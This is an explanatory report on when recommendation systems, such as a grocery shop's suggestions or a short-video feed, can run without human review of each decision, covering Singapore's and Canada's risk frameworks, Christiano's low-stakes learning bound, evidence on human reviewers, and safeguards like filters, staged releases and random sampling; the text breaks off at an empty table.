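# Recommendation systems that run without human review of each decision: when low stakes and reversibility justify it

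## What does it mean for a recommender to run without human review?

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommenders pick the next song on a streaming service, the products on a shop's front page and the posts in a social media feed. A single service often runs several, such as one for the home page and others for notifications and adverts. They make far too many choices for a person to check each one, and operators do not try. The usual defence is that a bad suggestion does little harm and the user can correct it by scrolling past. Judging that defence requires knowing what the software does, where people are involved and who is harmed by a bad list.

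This report uses two examples throughout. One is an online grocery shop that suggests food based on what each customer has browsed and bought. The other is a short-video feed that plays one clip after another for as long as the viewer keeps swiping.

### From catalogue to screen

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many for a recommender to evaluate in detail every time someone opens an app. It therefore works in stages, with fewer items and more computation per item at each one. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Better Feeds*, a guide for policymakers and product teams. The platform removes items that break its policies, picks out plausible candidates with a quick calculation, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order for side goals such as variety. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, describes a system that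 retrieves thousands of candidates from a catalogue of about a billion, cuts them to hundreds with a quick scoring step, and uses a more detailed model to put those in their final order.

The social network X has published the code of its "For You" feed, as heise online reported in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, so an outsider can follow one request from start to finish. According to the documentation supplied with the code (X, 2026), the software first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers recent posts by those accounts and posts by everybody else as candidates. To select posts by everybody else, one part of the model turns the user's history into a string of numbers and another part turns every post into a string of the same kind. The posts whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. Filters drop duplicates,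 old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, among them liking it, replying, lingering on it, pressing "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. A simple formula combines the predictions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

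Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of an action, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that action counts. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, keeps the top few and finally checks for deleted posts, spam and gore.

A grocery shop can use the same design with a formula based on other actions, such as looking at a product, adding it to the basket and buying it, and with a filter for out-of-stock items. In either case, the user's reaction becomes part of the history behind the next request and an example for the model to learn from. YouTube said in 2021 that its recommendation system was learning every day from more than 80 billion such signals. The model learns only from reactions to items that some version of the recommender selected,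 so the record is never an unbiased sample of what people like.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Those reactions can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately says about an item, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a press on "Not interested". Implicit feedback is what the system infers from behaviour, such as viewing time or a skipped clip. Researchers classify some reactions differently. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok's controls, count a like as explicit, while Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count it as implicit. Li and colleagues also interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, some of whom skip videos they would normally enjoy in the hope that the feed will offer something different. They call this intentional implicit feedback. Such a skip can look identical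 in the data to one made out of boredom.

Operators rely on implicit feedback because it is plentiful. Few users rate anything, and those who do tend to be more expressive, whereas everyone who opens a video feed produces viewing times. *Agentic AI* (2026) lists other advantages that researchers have seen in behavioural signals: they avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently, and they record what people do instead of what they say.

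Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured clicks, which rewarded any video with an enticing title and thumbnail. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. YouTube then added viewing time to the calculation, and views immediately fell by 20%. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company explained at the time that the change would favour videos people watch over those they click on and abandon. It also said that households watched several hours of television a day and that YouTube had a lot of growing to do. Moehring and colleagues note that more time on the platform also means more revenue for a service funded by advertising.

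But viewing time is a poor sign of what somebody wants. Google engineers Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a paper on YouTube's short-video feed. People may watch for a long time because they enjoy a video or because they are watching passively, and they may leave early because they dislike it, are quickly satisfied, or are looking for something else. Video length also distorts the measure, since thirty seconds may be all of one clip and a twentieth of another. Dividing viewing time by the clip's length biases the measure towards short videos instead. Three people who watch the same video to the end also have the same viewing time, even if one then scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike".

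Chang and colleagues tried to separate preference from these distortions. One part of their model predicts each reaction from only the video's length, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session. A second part models what the first leaves unexplained, and the ranking uses that remainder. In a live test on YouTube Shorts, the change raised the company's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

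Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey on how well the video that randomly chosen viewers had just seen matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules of thumb. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2%, so more than a third of the matches it identified were still wrong. Meta has every reason to publish an improvement, but the starting figure is harder to discount because it reflects badly on the company's earlier methods.

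The grocery shop has better evidence of what its customers want, because a purchase, unlike a swipe, costs them money. Even so, Moehring and colleagues list purchases among the ambiguous signals, since people buy on impulse. People also buy things for others, so a customer who buys cat food for a neighbour's cat can then see cat food recommendations for a month.

### In the loop, over the loop, out of the loop

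Writers on automation commonly distinguish three degrees of human involvement. Singapore's data protection authority, the PDPC, in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), defines them with everyday cases:

- With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. A doctor may use software to list possible diagnoses, but the doctor makes the diagnosis.
- With a human over the loop, the system runs by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The PDPC's example is satellite navigation, where the driver can change the route on the way.
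- With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts with no person involved. Here the PDPC's example is a product recommender.

A recommender runs without human review when no person checks each decision about what to show and in what order. Customers of the grocery shop still decide whether to buy the suggested yoghurt, but neither they nor anyone at the shop chose which of the hundreds of yoghurts in stock to put on the first screen.

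The PDPC strictly defines this third case as full control by the system with no option of human override, which fits real recommenders only at the level of the single item. Nobody approves the next clip in a video feed, but engineers can still change the formula that selects it, pull a video from circulation or switch the whole system off. Humans are therefore out of the loop for each item, but the running service can have people over the loop if the operator has assigned someone to watch it.

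### What people still decide

"No human review" means that nobody reviews each item. People still make many decisions beforehand, starting with the objective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X's formula gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. Post B, with chances of 8%, 0.5% and 0.01%, scores 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.125 and ranks first. If someone at the company doubles the weight of a reply, post A rises to 0.20 and overtakes post B, which rises only to 0.175. The model's predictions stay the same, but that person's change to a single weight reorders the feeds of millions of users.

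People also choose what goes in the catalogue and which rules apply to it. A grocer decides which products to stock, whether wine may be suggested, and whether profit margin counts in the score. X says it has removed every hand-made feature from its system and leaves relevance to the model, but the system still uses the weights, the age limit on posts, and the filters for spam and violence, none of which come from the model's predictions.

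Human judgement of individual items can also enter through samples. YouTube has human evaluators rate videos for accuracy, deception and potential harm, then trains software to reproduce their ratings across the whole site. Videos that the software classes as "borderline", meaning close to breaking the rules, rank lower in recommendations, though no person has looked at most of them. After YouTube began doing this in 2019, the time American viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%.

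Setting a recommender's weights gives a person real control, but only before the system makes a given suggestion. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), distinguishes oversight before a system goes into use from oversight while it is running. The EDPS regards the second as potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. When a recommender runs without human review of each item, nobody can stop a particular bad suggestion before it appears.

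### Low-stakes and reversible

Whether giving up human review matters depends on the stakes and the reversibility of the decisions, two properties that people tend to confuse. *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano's essay on how to train AI systems safely, defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period does. "Long" here means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. For example, it doesn't matter if a shop shows one customer the wrong crackers, but it does if the shop shows them to everybody for a year, which gives it plenty of time to notice the problem.

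A decision is reversible if the person affected, or the operator, can undo its effect soon and at small cost. The PDPC likewise lists the reversibility of a harm as a factor separate from its severity, and connects it with the affected person's ability to obtain recourse, that is, to have a decision explained, changed or reviewed. All four combinations of the two properties occur in everyday life:

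| | Reversible | Not reversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-stakes** | The shop suggests crackers the customer dislikes. The customer scrolls past. | The video feed gives away the score of a match the viewer meant to watch that evening. The viewer cannot unlearn it, and by the weekend no longer cares. |
| **High-stakes** | The shop recommends a yearly delivery plan, and a household signs up with money it needs for rent. It cancels the next morning and gets an immediate refund. | The shop suggests a sauce containing peanuts to a customer with a severe peanut allergy, who trusts the suggestion and eats it. |

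The delivery plan is tolerable only because the refund works. Without it, the same recommendation would move one cell to the right, even with the same software. Reversibility often depends more on the arrangements around a recommender, such as a returns policy or a complaints desk, than on the recommender itself.

### Who a recommendation affects

Stakes also differ from one person to another. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) classifies the parties with an interest in a recommender, which this report simplifies to four groups: the person who sees the recommendation; the person or firm being ranked, such as a biscuit maker in a grocery shop or a creator in a video feed; the operator, which has its own aims, such as larger baskets or longer sessions; and everyone else affected. The paper's examples of this last group are a songwriter who earns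 royalties when a streaming service recommends somebody else's recording, and children who receive the books a recommender suggested to their teacher.

These interests can conflict. In Burke and colleagues' hypothetical music service, the operator earns more by favouring popular artists, so lesser-known artists struggle to find an audience. Researchers have nonetheless focused almost entirely on the person who receives the recommendation. Official guidance can have the same focus. In its risk matrix example of an online food shop, the PDPC considers the harm of a suggestion that does not suit the customer, and rates it as minor because the customer need not buy. That rating is reasonable for the customer, but a small biscuit maker whose product slips from the first row to the fifth may lose a good part of its sales, and it cannot avoid that loss by ignoring the recommendation.

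## Why can small, reversible errors be left to an automatic system?

Checking a recommendation can cost more than the mistake it would prevent. Suppose a bad suggestion in an online grocery shop does at most one cent's worth of harm in wasted time and annoyance, and an employee who earns $20 an hour needs five seconds to check each suggestion. Each check then costs the shop about 2.8 cents. For a million suggestions, the shop would pay nearly $28,000 to prevent harm worth at most $10,000. The checks would also make customers wait for the page, and they would probably prevent little of the harm, because the employee knows no more than the software about what each customer likes.

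The same calculation gives a different result for a dangerous product. If one suggestion in a million caused a severe allergic reaction, and each reaction did $500,000 worth of harm, the average suggestion would carry 50 cents of expected harm. A five-second check would cost less than that, and an allergen filter would cost even less. An operator therefore has to know whether the decisions it is automating are minor or serious. Singapore and Canada have both written guidance for distinguishing the two, and Christiano has worked out mathematically why an operator can leave the minor ones to a system that keeps learning.

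### Singapore's severity and probability matrix

The PDPC recommends a grid for deciding how closely to involve people. One axis is the severity of the harm a decision could do to the person or organisation it concerns, and the other is the probability of that harm. Each organisation has to define harm for its own setting, since a wrong diagnosis in a hospital is very different from a wrong suggestion in a clothes shop. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, the PDPC's one-page summary for businesses, recommends moving from leaving people out of the loop to putting them over it, and then in it, as severity and probability rise.

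The framework is voluntary, and the PDPC does not expect the two axes to settle every case. An organisation may also consider whether human involvement is practical. In high-speed financial trading, for example, nobody could approve each order. Singapore has since added guidance for newer technology, including a framework for AI agents, which the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners described in *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The 2020 framework is still the relevant one for recommenders. It covers "traditional AI", meaning models that make predictions from historical data, according to the government-backed AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024).

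The PDPC illustrates the grid with an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The shop defines harm as a suggestion that does not meet the customer's perceived needs, and rates its severity as low because the customer still decides whether to buy. The probability of harm depends on how good the software is, but the PDPC concludes that the shop needs no human involvement whether that probability is high or low. The shop could run the recommender without review even if customers ignored 49 out of every 50 suggestions. It should still repeat the assessment regularly in case the risks or society's norms have changed.

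Firms with more to lose have kept people involved. Suade Labs, whose software prepares financial institutions' data for regulators, keeps a person in the loop because a wrong answer could be expensive for a client. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank used the same grid for a model for detecting money laundering and put people over the loop. Mastercard similarly scores the risk of each proposed AI project, sends high-risk proposals to a council of executives and lets low-risk ones go ahead without that review.

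The Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that acts as the PDPC, also gives the food-shop example in its *Annex C*, with a warning. The recommender keeps promoting sugary drinks to customers with a particular profile. Concern about diabetes grows after the launch, and the shop may have to adjust the model to promote fewer of these drinks.

None of those suggestions is a mistake under the example's definition of harm, because the customers like lemonade, so the suggestion meets their perceived needs, and they can refuse every bottle. A shop could therefore score perfectly on its chosen measure while its customers' health got worse. The harm comes from the pattern of suggestions, but the grid rates one decision at a time. The PDPC recognises that some risks appear only in a group, and gives the example of a popular stock recommendation algorithm. If enough investors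 follow it, they may all buy and sell at the same time and make the market more volatile.

IMDA's remedy is for people to periodically review the whole system. The software can still make each suggestion on its own, but the case for automation then depends on somebody carrying out the review and thinking to ask about diabetes.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has made a similar idea binding on its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, which differ partly in how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them:

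| Level | Impact | Usual effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Optional: the system may decide alone |
| **II** | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Optional: the system may decide alone |
| **III** | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| **IV** | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

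At levels III and IV, people must also intervene at specific points in the decision process. A level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head before it goes into use, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

These rules predate the government's amendment of the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The draft amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between levels II and III. It added that people at the two lower levels take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions, which amounts to putting them over the loop. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guidance to the amended directive, still has four levels that vary with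 duration and reversibility, and still requires more human involvement at higher levels.

One system at level I works much like a recommender, using machine learning to put active claims first in a department's workload. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* allow it to do so without direct human involvement. A claim placed too low presumably waits longer, which could hurt a claimant who is short of money, but the claim remains intact and an official can still move it up.

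Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and each level covers a quarter of that scale, from level I (up to 25%) to level IV (above 75%). Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as audit trails and a way for people to challenge a decision. A department that scores at least 80% on these may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points, or 53%, would be at level III. The deduction would lower it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Canada thus allows good safeguards to replace a human decision-maker, at least near the boundary.

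Reversibility may also count for little in the total score. The impact questions together are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total, and they cover other subjects besides reversibility. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other points would be at level II, though this is unlikely because a system with grave effects usually also collects points for sensitive data and for the kind of decision it makes. A more practical weakness is that departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they cannot answer a question. A department that does not know whether it can reverse an effect therefore gets the score for the least risky answer.

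The directive covers administrative decisions in roughly 97 federal institutions and does not apply to shops. An administrative decision is one made under legal powers that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a permit or benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes email spam filters and chatbots that direct people to government websites, so some of the software most like a recommender is exempt even within government.

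Canada's reasoning is still useful for recommenders, even though a customer can ignore a suggested yoghurt and an applicant cannot ignore the rejection of a permit, because it does not rely on the user's freedom to refuse. Automation is acceptable at the lower levels because the effects of a decision are small and pass quickly, and departments at every level must offer people any existing means of challenging the decision. The biscuit maker whose product has slipped down the page is in much the same position as the applicant and would also benefit from a quick correction.

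### Why retraining can take the place of review

Singapore and Canada both use the stakes of a decision to determine whether a person should check it. Christiano's 2021 essay explains what happens to errors when nobody checks. He wanted to separate two problems in training AI systems: choosing a good objective, and ensuring that a system never does something disastrous in an unfamiliar situation. He argues that the second problem largely disappears if a few decisions can never matter much on their own.

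Small, reversible errors can be left to an automatic system because it can learn from them, so the operator does not have to foresee unfamiliar situations. If a heatwave arrives and a grocery shop's recommender goes on suggesting soup, customers ignore the soup, their reactions become training data, and after the next round of training the recommender suggests salad. Adapting takes a few days of poor suggestions, which do little harm even when added together. Software that controls a chemical plant cannot learn about explosions this way, because a single error could be disastrous.

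Christiano makes the argument precise with three quantities:

- $T$ is the number of decisions the system makes.
- $\rho$ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one decision can cost. It is the largest difference in expected value between any two outputs the system could give at that point, assuming that it behaves well from then on.
- $k$ is the latency, which is how many decisions pass before the system can learn from the result of any one of them. If $k$ is 100, the shop makes about another hundred suggestions before a customer's reaction to the first can influence what it shows.

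Reversibility affects $\rho$ through the assumption that the system behaves well afterwards. $\rho$ is small if good suggestions tomorrow can make up for a bad one today, but it includes any damage that later good behaviour cannot repair. For the customer with the peanut allergy, a bad suggestion could be fatal, and $\rho$ would then include the loss of the rest of their life.

The aim is for the system's total result to fall short of what a well-behaved system would have achieved by no more than

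$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

The $O$ means that the expression leaves out a fixed multiplier. The product $\rho k$ is the damage the system could do before it can learn from any of it. The bound is attractive because the square root of $T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so four times as many decisions only double the permitted loss.

The first of two steps toward the bound is to show that the total loss is the sum of the losses at each decision. For example, three suggestions might together be worth 30 cents to a customer if the shop chose all of them well. The shop chooses the first one badly, so the customer can now get at most 29 cents. The second is good, so 29 cents remains possible. The third is bad, and the customer ends up with 28 cents. The two-cent shortfall is the sum of the losses at the three decisions, 1 + 0 + 1. The operator can therefore keep the total loss small by reducing the losses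 on individual decisions.

The second step is to show that training reduces these losses. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, slightly adjusts the numbers inside a model after each result, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Large adjustments make the model overreact to one-off events, such as a customer buying cat food for a neighbour, while small ones make it slow to improve. With adjustments of a suitable size, and under conditions described below, the total loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Christiano analyses the case where the system learns after every decision and expects longer delays to give essentially the same result, with the bound growing in proportion to $k$.

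### What the bound is worth in dollars

Assume that a bad suggestion costs at most one cent and that the latency is 100 decisions, and ignore the hidden multiplier. For a million suggestions, the square root of $T$ is 1,000, so the bound is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 cents, or $1,000. If every suggestion were as bad as possible, the loss would be $10,000. The same calculation for other numbers of decisions gives:

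| Decisions ($T$) | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss | Bound as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $100 | 100% |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| 100 million | $10,000 | $1 million | 1% |

The permitted loss keeps growing in dollars but shrinks as a share of the possible loss, which is the best argument for letting a recommender run without human review. A shop whose employees checked all 100 million suggestions, at 2.8 cents each, would spend about $2.8 million to avoid a loss that retraining can limit to $10,000.

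The first row of the table shows where the argument stops working. The bound as a share of the largest possible loss is

$$\frac{\rho k \sqrt{T}}{\rho T} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Once $k$ reaches the square root of $T$, this share reaches 100%, and the bound is no tighter than the obvious limit of one cent lost per suggestion. With a latency of 100, this is true for the first 10,000 suggestions, and with a latency of 1,000, for the first million. Because $\rho$ cancels out, making each error cheaper reduces the loss in dollars but does not make the bound informative any sooner.

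Large services can easily reach this limit because latency is measured in decisions, not hours. If the short-video feed shows a billion clips a day and retrains its model every night, $k$ is about a billion. The bound then gives no guarantee until $T$ exceeds $k^2$, or a billion billion clips, which would take 2.7 million years to show. Retraining every minute would reduce $k$ to about 700,000 and the wait to about sixteen months.

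The bound is only an upper limit, and tighter ones exist for learning from delayed results, so these figures do not mean that the feed is doing any harm. They do mean that an operator cannot justify confidence by the number of its decisions unless it also learns from them quickly. If a shop doubles its customers but still retrains once a week, then over a year both $k$ and $T$ are twice as large, and the share in the formula is about 41% higher.

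### What has to be true of a real recommender

Singapore's example and Christiano's argument together depend on five premises:

- Each loss is bounded. No suggestion may cost more than $\rho$, and an average is no comfort to the customer with the peanut allergy. At a latency of 100, the shop could suggest the sauce to about a hundred such customers before it learnt anything. Dangers of this kind need a fixed rule, such as an allergen filter, which does not wait for anyone to get hurt.
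- The operator notices the errors. If a customer leaves the suggested crackers on the shelf, the shop has a record of it. It has no record of how much the customer would have enjoyed a brand it never suggested.
- Correction is quick. Latency runs from the decision until its result changes the model, however often the shop retrains in between. If a suggestion contributes to an illness that appears ten years later, $k$ includes ten years of decisions, even for a shop that retrains every night.
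- The objective measures what matters. Retraining brings a model closer to whatever the operator has chosen to measure.
- The user can refuse. This is the PDPC's reason for rating the severity as low, and Christiano's argument does not mention it. In practice it helps to keep $\rho$ small. It is more convincing for a shop, where nothing happens until the customer pays, than for a video feed that starts the next clip by itself, since viewers must see part of a clip before they can reject it.

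The premises tend to fail together. An operator with the wrong objective will also fail to notice the errors, because they don't count as errors under that objective.

The argument depends most on its premise about the objective. To derive the bound, Christiano assumes that the operator can calculate exactly how good each possible output would be. He immediately acknowledges that nobody can, partly because the best choice may depend on facts that take years to emerge. He set the other difficulties aside so that researchers could work on this one. A company that defends its recommender by saying that the stakes are low and the model keeps learning is assuming that it has the right objective, which is the problem Christiano left open.

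Frequent retraining doesn't correct a recommender's errors if the model learns from a poor measure of what viewers want. Viewers disagreed with Meta's earlier rules of thumb about half the time. If Meta had retrained its model on those rules every minute, the model would have followed them very closely without matching viewers' judgments any better.

### Convexity and slow deterioration

The square-root bound also has a mathematical condition: the loss must be convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a system that always moves downhill ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Formally, for any two settings $a$ and $b$ of the model, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

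$$f(\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b) \le \lambda f(a) + (1-\lambda) f(b)$$

where $f$ is the loss. In words, a mixture of two settings is never worse than the corresponding mixture of their losses. Neural networks, which most large recommenders now use, do not have this property. If an engineer trains two networks separately and averages their numbers, the result is often useless even when both of the originals work well. The loss has many dips of different depths, and training may settle in a shallow one.

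Christiano accepts that the proof does not cover neural networks, but he expects something like the bound to hold for them anyway. He argues that if training cannot find the best possible model, the same limit applies to a well-behaved system, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that the experiments he knows of broadly agree with the theory and that he would change his mind if others did not. His expectation is reasonable, but an operator that cites the bound for a neural network should say that it has not been proven for that case.

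For a recommender, the choice of objective is probably a more serious concern than the gap in the proof. If training gets stuck, the shop makes mediocre suggestions, and disappointing sales give somebody a reason to investigate. But sales may be excellent even when the shop has chosen the wrong objective, so nobody may think to check it.

Christiano does not think low stakes guarantee safety. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. He writes that AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand what the systems were doing. Things would get worse through a thousand small steps that nobody understood, with no sudden event to alert people.

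The sugary drinks are an everyday example of this. No single bottle matters, and the customer can refuse each one. But if the shop trains its recommender on purchases, every bottle sold counts as a success, and the next round of training makes the recommender more likely to suggest lemonade again. Retraining was supposed to correct the system's errors, but it reinforces this one, and lower latency speeds up the reinforcement.

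## What has to replace the human reviewer?

If an online shop makes 100 million recommendations a day, checking each one for five seconds would take 500 million seconds, or about 17,400 eight-hour shifts without a break. Five seconds is optimistic. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, which took them about 50 seconds per figure. At that speed, the shop would need about 174,000 shifts a day.

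Reviewers who were rushed would not be able to check decisions properly. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) states that an employee who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day must read 21 pages a minute. The AEPD adds that reviewers must be able to step in before a decision takes effect, but a video feed chooses the next clip in the time it takes to swipe, which is too fast for a person to step in.

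An operator can reduce the work by checking items instead of recommendations. A grocer with 30,000 products can check each one once, however often the system recommends it. But checking items cannot catch errors that depend on the customer, such as recommending a sauce containing peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy.

### What a reviewer would add

Even if a shop could afford the shifts, human review might not work. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also concluded that the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty systems and avoid responsibility for the harm. Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV depends on the ability Green doubts. Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability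 Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

Experiments published since then mostly support Green. Beck and colleagues planted errors in the figures they showed people. Participants caught 82% of the miscopied numbers, but 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the task's rules. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. Bad recommendations probably resemble the harder errors, since an unsuitable suggestion is rarely as obvious as a misspelt word.

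Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong places. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) let some of their 292 participants adjust an algorithm's predictions. These participants were less likely to intervene when the predictions were worst, and the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals followed a discriminatory system's advice as readily as a fair one's.

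Software that points out likely errors can lead reviewers to agree with findings they would not have made themselves. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes people checking AI-generated video adverts for products. On 60 of the adverts, two reviewers who could not see the software's findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. When reviewers could see the findings, the majority marked it as wrong in 58%. Reviewers accepted three quarters of the findings about products, although fewer than half matched the judgments of people who had not seen them.

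There is also good evidence that AI assistance can improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court files in cases that the defendant has not contested. It raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their time by more than a quarter. These reviewers had definite questions to answer, such as whether the debtor's address was right, and the documents contained the answers. A shop can ask similar questions about allergens or age limits, but a reviewer can't look up whether a customer would like soup tonight.

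*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a company's review office. Still, the results give an operator little reason to expect a reviewer who approves each suggestion to catch most of the bad ones.

An AI model could do the reviewing instead, which would remove the problem of the shifts but not the difficulty with the soup. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested one such reviewer on drafts with planted errors. It caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Thorough automatic review is therefore possible where there is a fact to look up and the operator pays for enough checks.

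However, employees did more than approve decisions. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, point out that front-line staff use common sense when the rules do not fit a customer, and that managers can ask them why they made a decision. A grocer's assistant also hears complaints. An operator that removes the assistant needs other ways to prevent, notice and correct errors.

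### Rules and tests before release

A rule that bars a whole class of items, such as the grocery shop's allergen filter, is the quickest safeguard because it works before anyone sees the item. It applies the same way to all 100 million recommendations, but it misses mislabeled products and problems nobody foresaw.

It also misses whatever the operator did not build it to cover. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a human rights review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine. Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it detected potentially rule-breaking posts at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. The reviewers thought the missing software was the likely reason. Someone who saw only one missed Hebrew post might take it for an isolated mistake and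 not notice that the gap affected the whole language.

Testing before release can catch some of the faults that rules miss. Engineers can run a new version on yesterday's requests and compare its lists with the ones customers saw. Within hours, they can find empty pages, a broken allergen filter or a sudden increase in recommendations for one brand of crackers. They can also create test accounts, such as one that buys only baby food, and check the recommendations each account gets.

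The next test has to involve real customers, because the tests before it cannot show how customers will react to suggestions that no earlier version made.

### Staged release and automatic halts

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users, often about 1%, and compares them with similar users who still have the old one. If the system makes 100 million suggestions a day and the new version makes one serious error in every 10,000, a full release produces 10,000 errors a day and a 1% release produces 100. The operator chooses measurements in advance, such as complaints, refunds and blocked accounts, and programs the release to stop if any of them gets much worse.

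This catches large faults quickly and small ones slowly. Suppose customers normally report one suggestion in 1,000 as unsuitable, and the 1% group sees a million suggestions a day. That group and an equally large group on the old version would each produce about 1,000 reports a day, and chance would typically make the two totals differ by about 45. A fault that raises reports by 10% adds 100 a day, which stands out after one day. A fault that raises them by 1% adds 10 a day and takes about 100 days to stand out as clearly, because detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes 100 times as much data. In practice both take longer, since a few annoyed customers file many of the reports.

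Tracking more measurements also produces more false alarms. If an operator tracks 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and stops a release whenever any alarm goes off, it will stop about 64% of harmless releases ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Its engineers will soon ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let more small faults through.

A staged release also misses harms that appear only at full scale. When 1% of customers get a version that ranks a small biscuit maker lower, the maker loses at most about 1% of its sales through the shop and may not notice. After the full release, it may have to close. A measurement can also halt a release only if it gets worse, so none of the shop's sales figures would halt a version that sells more lemonade.

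### Long-running comparison groups

The lemonade problem requires a comparison that lasts longer than one release. An operator can keep a small random group of users on an old version or on unpersonalised lists for months while everyone else receives each update. If the shop then finds that customers with the recommender buy 8% more sugar than similar customers without it, the recommender is the likely cause.

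A comparison group that receives none of the updates also reveals damage that accumulates from one update to the next. Twenty updates that each lower customer satisfaction by 0.2% can all pass their own tests, but together they lower it by about 4%.

The method takes months, and people in the comparison group may get a worse service in the meantime. It also misses changes that affect both groups. If biscuit makers switch to sweeter recipes because the recommender promotes them, every customer finds sweeter biscuits on sale, and comparing the two groups shows no difference. The method can also detect a change in sugar only if someone at the shop thinks to measure it.

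### Random samples for human inspection

People can still review a sample of individual recommendations. Random selection matters because it gives every recommendation a known chance of being reviewed, whereas complaints reveal only the errors that users notice and report.

A clean sample puts an upper limit on the error rate, though a weaker one than it may seem. If a fraction $p$ of all recommendations contains a serious error, the chance of finding none among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The limit with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

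$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 30,000 items are checked and none has a serious error, the rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 10,000. At 100 million recommendations a day, there could still be up to 10,000 serious errors daily.

| Items inspected, all clean | Upper limit on error rate | Errors still possible per day | Shifts at five seconds an item |
|---|---|---|---|
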